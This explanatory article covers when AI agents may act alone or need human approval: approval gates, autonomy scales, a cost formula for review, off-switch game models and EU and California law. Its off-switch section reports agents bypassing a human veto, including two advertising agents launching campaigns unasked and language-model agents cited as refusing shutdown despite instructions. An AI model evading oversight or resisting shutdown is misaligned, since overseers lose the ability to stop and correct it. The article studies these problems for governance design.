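# When AI agents can govern themselves and when a human must approve

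## Human approval, supervision and self-governing agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, often through tools or machines such as an email account, a web browser, a payment system or a robot arm. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to its user. An agent's wrong action can do harm before anyone notices, so an organisation that uses agents has to decide how to control them. It can have a person approve their actions, or it can rely on rules that software, including other agents, enforces without waiting for a person. Many arrangements combine the two.

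Researchers define "agent" differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions within some environment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the software must make plans to fit the situation, in an environment where the same action does not always have the same result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To qualify, a product had to, among other things, make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. The broad definition is best for questions of control, because a simple program with access to a bank account can do more damage than a sophisticated one without it.

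### Gates, switches and limits

A hypothetical case from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish the terms. The leader of a research group hands her correspondence to an agent, which sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, journalists and collaborators, and some of what she knows is confidential.

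Under human approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", an action doesn't happen until a person permits it. For example, the agent drafts a reply to a journalist, but the reply isn't sent until the group leader clicks "send". Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent sends the reply without waiting for her, while she watches a running list of the agent's actions and can step in.

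In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the approving person a gate and the supervising person a switch. One can tell them apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If an agent's message isn't sent until she approves it, she is a gate, however routine her approval has become, and her absence delays the message. If the message is sent after ten minutes unless she cancels it, she is a switch, and her absence lets any error in it through.

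An approver who clicks without reading can let a harmful action through. Baum and Laux don't count such a person as an overseer, because their definition requires someone who is prepared for the task and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially. A well-equipped supervisor may protect people better than an approver who doesn't read the requests.

The choice between approval and supervision depends partly on time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval for separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision where people cannot decide fast enough. One machine can need both. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could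 react. The driver can adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand. Whether a human is in the loop can therefore be answered only for each type of action, not for the car as a whole.

Operating limits are conditions that people set in advance, within which a system may act without approval. A group leader could let her agent book any meeting under an hour, forbid it to mention unpublished results, and require it to refer anything from a journalist to a person. Afterwards she reads the logs and revises the limits. Baum and colleagues connect this to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, which has five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring over long periods, because their attention drifts. Operating limits move most of the human work to planning and teaching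 before the agent acts, and to learning afterwards.

In self-governance, agents or their software apply rules to one another, and sometimes write them, without a person approving each action. Suppose the group leader's agent arranges meetings directly with her collaborators' agents. Another agent reads every outgoing message and blocks any that mentions unpublished results. If one agent repeatedly fails to keep its bookings, the others stop accepting its requests. In a stronger version, the agents also amend the booking rules. People may have written the original rules and may keep a way to shut everything down, but no person reads the individual messages.

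### Distributed, decentralised, autonomous

"Distributed", "decentralised" and "autonomous" mean different things, though writers on agents often use them as if one implied the others. In a distributed system, many machines or agents share the work and communicate with one another. Governance is decentralised when no single party makes, applies and changes the rules. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

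A system can be distributed and fairly autonomous without having decentralised governance. Consider a fleet of warehouse robots that find their own way and pick items without instructions, while one operator watches a dashboard. If one company writes all the rules and can change them overnight, the fleet's governance is completely centralised, even though the work is distributed and the robots are fairly autonomous.

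The inbox example gives a similar result. Suppose the firm supplying the agent replaces the "send" button with an automatic checker that reads each draft. This removes human approval and makes the agent more autonomous, but the firm still writes the checker's rules and runs the checker. A system can also combine decentralised governance with human approval. For example, three universities could share a booking system whose rules change only when all three agree, and still require an administrator to approve every booking.

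The confusion matters because people assume an arrangement has protections that actually come from a different property. Spreading work over many robots guards against the breakdown of one robot, but not against a bad rule that all of them follow. Agents with different owners may not judge independently either. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Several agents checking one another could therefore share a fault that makes them all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

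### Four questions for any arrangement

Saying who writes the rules, who checks actions, who can stop the system and who is accountable for harm describes an arrangement better than any of its labels. For the inbox, the answers might be as follows.

| How the inbox runs | Who writes the rules | Who checks actions | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The group leader | The group leader, before each message goes out | The group leader, by withholding approval | The group leader |
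| Human supervision | The group leader | The group leader, as messages go out | The group leader, if she notices in time | The group leader |
| The supplier's automatic checker | The supplier | The supplier's software | The supplier, and the group leader if she has a stop control | The group leader and the supplier, in shares that law or contract must settle |
| Self-governance among several owners' agents | The owners together, or the agents | The other agents | Each owner for her own agent, perhaps nobody for the whole | Each agent's owner, if anyone can trace the agent to her |

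Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents already on the market and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others carried out tasks autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers read documentation but did not test the products, so some agents may have stop options that are undocumented. Customers choosing an agent have much the same documents to rely on.

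Responsibility for harm is harder to assign. HubSpot, a maker of business software, lets its customers assemble agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, since HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets an agent to work is morally answerable for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their argument does not settle legal liability. In practice, an identified person or organisation, the accountable owner, has to answer for what the agent does, and it is much easier to name that owner before an accident than afterwards.

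### Levels of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea machines. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), later researchers refined the scale, and the car industry adopted its own levels for driving automation. Such scales rank how much a machine does and can obscure changes in the human's role. In a version from 2000, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats this step like any other, even though it changes the human's role from approving actions to stopping them.

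Feng and colleagues built their scale around the user's role. Applied to the inbox, their five levels look like this:

1. As an operator, the group leader runs the inbox herself, and the agent summarises a thread or suggests a phrase when she wants one.
2. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over any of its tasks.
3. As a consultant, she answers questions about her preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work.
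4. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires her consent.
5. As an observer, she can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. Autonomy is also separate from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that can only operate a calculator may run all day unattended, while one with access to dozens of tools may stop constantly for feedback.

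A "user" in this framework may be another AI agent, so an arrangement can have an approver without any human approval. An approver at level 4 also does not see everything, so the important design decision is which actions require approval. Staufer and colleagues found that some agents working through a computer's command line ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

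### Three positions on how far to go

Mitchell and her co-authors at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Other writers define the term differently. A browser agent that shuts its user out until the task is finished reaches the top of Feng's scale, but it falls below the top of Mitchell's if it uses only tools that its developers supplied. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and one scale it lists reserves the label for systems able to perform all tasks without oversight. A ban on "full autonomy" would cover very different products depending on the definition.

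Mitchell and colleagues base their case for the ban on a review of 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, for which they collected claims from research and product marketing. They conclude that risk grows as users hand over control, as do some benefits, such as efficiency and assistance, but they find no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. That step also removes developers' control over which code an agent can run. With that control, developers can, for example, block an agent from contacting outside parties, but an agent that writes its own code may find ways to do so that they did not foresee.

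Mitchell and colleagues give an example from 1980, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The episode supports human judgement backed by independent information, but gives less support to hurried approval of one email after another. The review is a reasoned classification and does not measure how often harm occurs. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of the top level of autonomy may usually outweigh the benefits, but allow two exceptions: material so complex that a user's intervention adds errors, and closed environments where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, so their position does not require a person to approve every action.

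Other writers start from the number of actions that need approval. If the group leader's agent handles forty items an hour and each takes her a minute to judge, approval takes forty minutes of every hour, and she has delegated very little. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see the same problem in large networks of agents. They think human checks on consequential outputs are "likely necessary", but warn that there could be too many outputs to check and that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking. They add that central oversight may not be possible when so many agents contribute to an outcome. They propose institutions for agents: a market with enforced rules, identities tied to legal owners, and human overseers with authority to intervene.

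Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, make a related proposal, mainly because they worry about power. They argue that a central regulator can fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, exclude the people its decisions affect, and become a single point of failure. Both proposals keep people involved. In this one, developers, regulators, auditors and others would vote on the rules, and software would enforce the results and pass some cases to humans. They acknowledge that they have not validated the proposal empirically.

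The argument from volume and the argument from power need separate answers. A person cannot approve every message, which is a good reason to automate some of the checking but not to decentralise the rules. One company's checker, or limits that the group leader sets herself, would reduce her workload just as much. The case for decentralisation also depends on the claim that no single party deserves trust with the rules or could oversee all the agents. That claim is more plausible for a market of agents with thousands of owners than for one person's inbox.

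The remaining position is to extend an agent's autonomy in steps as it proves reliable. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may at first only observe, then propose, then act after human approval, then act alone within bounded authority, and finally delegate some of that authority to other agents. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for agents that handle money, mentions a scheme of progressive validation modelled on the staged introduction of self-driving cars. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that human involvement should vary with the task as well as the agent. Where a mistake would be grave, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

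Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent fell short of the required success rate, a helper would approve or reject its steps, then offer advice, and so on until it passed.

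This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, not how much harm it does along the way. The certificate's designers say that it attests to a level of autonomy and does not prove safety. The group leader's agent could complete nearly all its tasks unaided and, in one of its few failures, send a confidential draft to a journalist.

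## Sorting actions by harm, reversibility and available time

The group leader's agent can use the same email account to confirm a meeting and to send a confidential draft to a journalist. Approving every action would take up most of her time, but without any approval step the agent could send the draft, so she should decide for each kind of action whether it needs her approval.

A category of action is usually narrower than a tool. "Sending email" is too broad, because the risk depends on the recipient and the content. Software must also be able to recognise each category, since it will decide which rule applies. "Messages to addresses outside the university" is cruder than "sensitive messages", but it is a better category because a program can apply it without error.

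### What to ask about an action

Sorting starts with how much harm an action could do. The typical error in most office tasks is trivial, so the worst plausible error is more informative. When an agent answers a group leader's email, a reply with the wrong meeting time requires an apology, while a reply that reveals a student's illness could harm the student for years. The estimate should include harm to other people. Otherwise the group leader will be too willing to automate actions whose risks fall on her correspondents.

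An action is reversible if its effects can be undone, which an "undo" button doesn't guarantee. An email program may be able to withdraw a message, but the recipient may already have read it. Reversal also depends on someone noticing in time. If a system keeps deleted files for thirty days, a deletion is reversible for thirty days. Engineers can sometimes make an action reversible by keeping a backup or delaying its effect, which may cost less than paying a reviewer. When they can't, an agent's good track record doesn't make the action recoverable. For this reason, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which proposes that agents earn release from approval through a run of clean approvals, permanently excludes unrecoverable actions.

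An action's total harm depends on how many people it affects as well as how much it harms each of them. An awkward sentence in one reply does little harm, but the same sentence in a template goes to everyone who writes in. Changing a template, a filter or a standing instruction therefore deserves more scrutiny than any single message it affects.

When an agent is uncertain about an action, asking for approval helps if the approver knows something the agent doesn't, or can find it out. For example, an agent that can't tell whether the group leader wants to accept an invitation can settle the matter by asking her. But if nobody knows how a new piece of software will behave, asking her adds little, and a trial on a copy of the system would be more useful.

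How to sort an action also depends on how much time remains before the decision becomes useless. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can find missing information by searching or by asking a person. Asking incurs a fee for submitting the question, another for the answer, and a penalty for waiting that grows with the expected delay. In one of its worked cases, the agent should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The model covers requests for information, but waiting for approval carries the same kind of penalty. The penalty is larger when the approver is a group leader who checks her requests twice a day than when it is one who answers within a minute, even if both spend the same time reading.

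If an action must be taken before any person could respond, requiring approval amounts to forbidding it. The organisation then has to either permit the action in advance, within operating limits, or design a safe state that the system can enter on its own to limit harm until a person decides what to do next. For example, a program that detects an intruder on one computer could disconnect that computer from the network and let an administrator decide whether to wipe it.

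Finally, some actions need a particular person's consent, even when they are very unlikely to do harm. If the agent proposes to send a student's medical note to another university, the group leader's approval can't replace the student's.

### When review pays for itself

Most actions are neither catastrophic nor a matter of consent, and for these a simple calculation shows whether human approval is worth its cost. Suppose an agent takes many actions of one kind, and let

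- p be the chance that an action is harmful, and L the loss if it is;
- h be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, so that 1 − h is the miss rate;
- c be the cost of reviewing one action, and D the cost of the delay;
- f be the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and B the value of a good action.

Without review, an action is worth (1 − p)·B − p·L on average. With review, some of the harm disappears, some of the good actions disappear too, and each action incurs the costs of review and delay. Its average value becomes (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − h)·L − c − D. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from review, which is positive when

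p·h·L > c + D + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the working time that review takes, the delay it causes and the good actions lost because of it.

Suppose an action has a probability p = 0.001 of going wrong and causing a loss L = $50,000, so the expected loss without review is $50 per action. Review and delay together cost $10 per action, and the reviewer never refuses a good action (f = 0). An attentive reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions saves $45, for a net gain of $35 per action. A reviewer who stops 10% saves $5, for a net loss of $5. Review breaks even when the share of harmful actions stopped, h, is 0.2. An organisation has to measure h because it can't infer it from a reviewer's job title.

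Whether review is worthwhile also depends on p, the probability that an action is harmful. With the attentive reviewer, review is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about one action in 4,500 is harmful. Estimating a probability that small requires a long record of the agent's work, and a few dozen harmless actions provide almost no evidence about it.

Wrong refusals can cost more than the reviewer's time. Suppose the attentive reviewer refuses one good action in twenty and each good action is worth $1,000. The lost value then averages about $50 an action, which exceeds the $45 of harm prevented even without the $10 for review and delay. The loss is smaller if the agent can correct a refused request and resubmit it.

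In simulations from *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of an environmental AI system that refers doubtful cases to a reviewer, review reduced costs only when a missed case was costly enough. When a miss cost 5 units, the system with review cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). Review made the system 19.2% cheaper when a miss cost 10 units and 78.4% cheaper when it cost 100. The reviewer's accuracy also mattered. The system classified 92.7% of cases correctly without review, 93.6% with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, and 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time. The human reviewers were simulated, so these figures don't measure how well people review.

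The formula treats each action separately, although one error can lead to others. If an agent records the wrong date for a conference, it may book the wrong flight and then decline an invitation for the wrong week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a similar calculation, where the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm of each exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm of each is below that cost. In the book's example, where the expected harm is a third of the review cost, the policy with the lowest total cost reviews 22% of actions. The numbers depend on an assumed rate of spread, and the calculation in effect assumes a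 perfect reviewer. Still, it gives a reason to check a sample of low-risk actions instead of exempting them all.

### Where the formula fails

Expected loss is a poor guide when an action could be catastrophic. Suppose an action could cause $10 billion of damage, and experts put the chance anywhere between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The expected loss is then between $10 and $100,000, so the formula can support either letting the agent act or requiring approval, depending on whose estimate is used. An organisation also can't recover from a loss that destroys it. A firm with $1 million in the bank should not accept a small chance of losing $2 million merely because the expected loss is less than a reviewer's fee.

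One remedy is to limit the probability of serious harm separately from the average loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out such a rule for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below a threshold and no greater than the cost of holding back, and if the chance of a loss above that threshold is also below a fixed limit. Suppose the threshold is $10, holding back costs $20, and the limit on the chance of a larger loss is one in 10,000. An action with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 has an expected loss of $5, so it passes the test on average loss but fails the test on probability. The second test requires a credible estimate of the probability. Until someone can supply one, the organisation should forbid the action or keep it with a person.

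Rights are a different kind of exception because the formula lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm, including harm to someone who never agreed to bear it. A patient's right to refuse treatment and a student's right to keep a record private still apply when the burden of asking exceeds the expected harm. It is clearer to write such rights down as rules, and apply the formula only to actions the rules permit, than to seek the same result by giving L an enormous value.

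Small steps can also add up to serious harm. Suppose an agent clears disk space by deleting copies of a dataset that has three. The first two deletions are reversible because at least one copy remains, but the third destroys the data, even though the agent uses the same command each time. An agent can also spend a year's budget in payments that are each too small to need approval, or reveal a manuscript one harmless paragraph at a time.

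To catch this, software has to check the running total as well as each step. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes software built around agents, in which the program coordinating them can call for human review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost, even if no single action requires it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits on the total damage an agent can do, such as isolated files, network restrictions, caps on the rate of requests and a maximum budget. These limits work even if nobody recognises the dangerous combination in advance. They also restrict useful work, so the designer has to find the tightest limits under which the agent can still do its job.

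### The off-switch game

The calculation so far considers the organisation's interests, but an agent may also have its own reasons to accept or avoid a human veto. An agent that pursues a fixed goal seems to have a reason to avoid one, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with a simple mathematical game between a human and a robot.

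The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either permit it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but unlike her, it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her.

Suppose the group leader's agent has drafted a reply to a journalist. It estimates an 80% chance that sending the reply would benefit her by 10 units and a 20% chance that it would harm her by 20 units. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks first and she always decides correctly, she approves the reply only when it would benefit her, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore achieves its own goal better by letting her decide.

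Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever, given the robot's information, the action could be either good or bad for the human. She switches the robot off only when the action would be bad for her, so her decision carries information and the robot has no reason to resist it. The argument fails if the robot treats the off switch as a random event, because being switched off then gives it no information about what the human wants.

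The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the group leader decides correctly 90% of the time, whether the reply is good or bad, asking her is worth 6.8, still more than the 4 from sending at once. If she is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth 3.2, and the agent would serve her better by sending the reply without asking. The two options are worth the same when she is right two-thirds of the time. The review formula gives the same answer with c and D set to zero, h set to her rate of correct decisions and f set to her rate of errors. With a perfect human and free review, the formula reduces to p·L > 0, which holds whenever harm is possible.

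Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving safely, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives exactly when a robot should defer to a human if its beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve. The robot should defer as long as the size of the average value it expects, positive or negative, is at most σ²/2β, where σ² measures its uncertainty and β the human's tendency to err. Doubling the human's tendency to err halves the range in which the robot should defer.

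Both papers assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. But an approver who clicks without reading is as likely to let through a disastrous action as a trivial one. The boundary may therefore overstate the value of human approval when reviewers are tired.

A designer can make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined what happens when asking questions has a downside. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs, and corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction.) They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should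 shut down before picking up each mug. It would do nothing its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. If the model counts each interruption as a loss, the best policy is to ask only when the answer is worth more than that loss. The agent then sometimes acts on an uncertain judgement without giving anyone a chance to stop it.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. Each combination is equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 if it matches her system and −1 if it doesn't, because it then fails harmlessly. Code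 for version 2.0 is worth 5 if it matches and −5 if it doesn't, because it then crashes the computer.

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the old-version code without asking and asks only about the new-version code. So always asking isn't necessarily best, even when the human is perfectly rational. If the agent could tell her which code it has, she could approve only the matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. An approval request should therefore show the reviewer what the agent knows. Garber and colleagues also warn that limited communication can backfire, because it sometimes makes the best-performing agent defer less.

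Several agents can bypass a human even when each would defer to her on its own, so testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, under a manager who can stop either one. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If an agent waits for permission, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. To prevent that, each agent launches its campaign without asking. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem doesn't arise when the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but even small departures from that condition can cause it.

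All these results concern idealised agents that correctly pursue a human's interests. They show when a veto has value, but not whether a commercial agent will respect one. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, sometimes despite explicit instructions. An organisation that relies on a veto should therefore enforce it with software that the agent can't change.

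### Deny, allow or ask a person

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. An organisation can turn the sorted actions into rules that software applies to each request. Huang and Zhou describe the usual arrangement, which they call an approval gate. The software first blocks any action on a list of forbidden actions, then permits any action on a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person.

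The software checks prohibitions before permissions, so it blocks any action that matches both. Suppose the group leader allows all messages to colleagues but forbids any mention of unpublished results outside the group. The software would then block a message about those results to a colleague in another department. An action that nobody anticipated matches neither kind of rule, so the software sends it to a person instead of letting it go ahead.

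Huang and Zhou warn that this default can produce so many requests that people approve them by reflex. The group leader can prevent this by writing more precise rules for the most common requests. If most of them concern meetings with known collaborators, she can allow meetings under an hour without approval and still review the rest. She also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. These should lead to refusal or to a safe state, whichever does less harm.

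The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities supports this selective approach. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026. According to the last of the ten principles in its companion report on agents, people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. They should instead make structured decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Besides approving actions, people can monitor agents live, review actions in batches and use AI to assist with oversight. Organisations may relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

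The companion report also cites guidance from Singapore's government, which lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. The second trigger would send every irreversible action to a person, even trivial ones. An agent can't unsend a "thank you" email, for example, but its owner wouldn't want to approve each one. Reversibility has to be weighed together with the size of the harm. The consensus records what experts and developers agree is good practice, and the report notes that the evidence behind its principles varies in maturity.

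The table below applies the questions to the group leader's agent and the computers it can reach. Another organisation could reasonably put some of these actions in a different class.

| Action | Worst plausible harm | Can someone undo it? | Time to decide | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a message for the group leader | She overlooks a point | Yes, by reading the original | Hours | Allow |
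| Book a meeting of under an hour with a collaborator | A wasted hour | Yes, until it starts | Hours | Allow, and check a sample |
| Pay a known supplier $40 | A small loss, or a large one if repeated | Sometimes | Days | Allow up to a monthly total, then ask |
| Reply to a journalist | A damaging statement in print | No | Hours | Ask the group leader |
| Send a student's medical note to another university | Lasting loss of privacy | No | Days | Ask the student, then the group leader |
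| Send unpublished results outside the group | Loss of confidentiality for every co-author | No | Days | Deny |
| Delete a copy of a dataset | Permanent loss, if it is the last copy | Only while another copy exists | Days | Allow while two tested copies would remain, otherwise ask |
| Disconnect a computer that appears to be under attack | Interrupted work | Yes, by reconnecting it | Seconds | Allow, and tell an administrator at once |

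## What the law requires and who is responsible

The law can require a human decision even when software would be cheaper or more accurate. If a statute requires a person to decide whether to dismiss an employee, the employer can't hand the decision to software merely because the software makes fewer mistakes. Laws on automated systems may require that a person make the decision, that a person be able to intervene, or that someone answer for any harm afterwards. People often call all three "human oversight", but each can apply without the others.

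Suppose the group leader's university uses an agent to screen applicants for a research post. Under a duty to decide, the agent may not reject anyone until a person agrees, so the university needs what Baum and Laux call a gate. Under a duty to allow intervention, the agent may reject applicants by itself as long as a trained member of staff can override and stop it, so what they call a switch is enough. A liability rule permits either arrangement, but the university must pay if the agent discriminates unlawfully.

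### The power to intervene: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine among the areas covered. An agent that screens job applicants would fall within these areas, but one that only books meetings normally would not.

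The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

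None of this requires a person to approve each action. A system that rejects loan applications automatically could satisfy Article 14 if a competent person monitors it and can reverse its decisions. Data protection law may still restrict such a system.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation that gives the job to a clerk who can't judge the output breaks this rule, however conscientious the clerk is. Whether a regulator would notice depends on how it inspects. *How to Test for Compliance* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The organisation might pass a checklist because it has a trained employee and a stop button, but fail an experiment in which someone plants errors for the clerk to find.

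Article 14 does require human approval for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

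According to Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The recital also allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. If each checker misses 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If they err on the same blurred photographs, they could miss close to 10%, so the second check would add almost nothing.

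Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days beforehand. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

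### A duty to decide: the GDPR and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. It covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their side of the case and demand that a human intervene.

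Much depends on the word "solely". In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU considered it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay. A lender had refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, applicants would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny making a decision.

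The judgment concerned the agency that produced the score and didn't set a standard for the lender's staff. But the judgment makes it risky to assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because there is a human at the end of the process. Europe's data protection authorities address human review more directly in their guidelines. They expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An approver who can't judge what he approves wouldn't meet those requirements, so the decision would still count as solely automated.

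The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and opposes the proposal to alter that structure. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among member states that appeared to drop the change. The draft is not final, and the existing article applies until an amendment takes effect.

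California has a narrower law, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her.

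Under this rule, if the approver can't corroborate the system's output, the employer must proceed as if he had rejected it. But the statute lets him corroborate it with either independent evidence or the same data the system used. If a faulty warehouse scanner records a worker as idle for two hours, a manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same two hours and wrongly corroborate the record, whereas interviewing the worker's colleagues might reveal the error.

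The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the phrase. The burden of proof may help employees. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court may also award punitive damages and legal fees.

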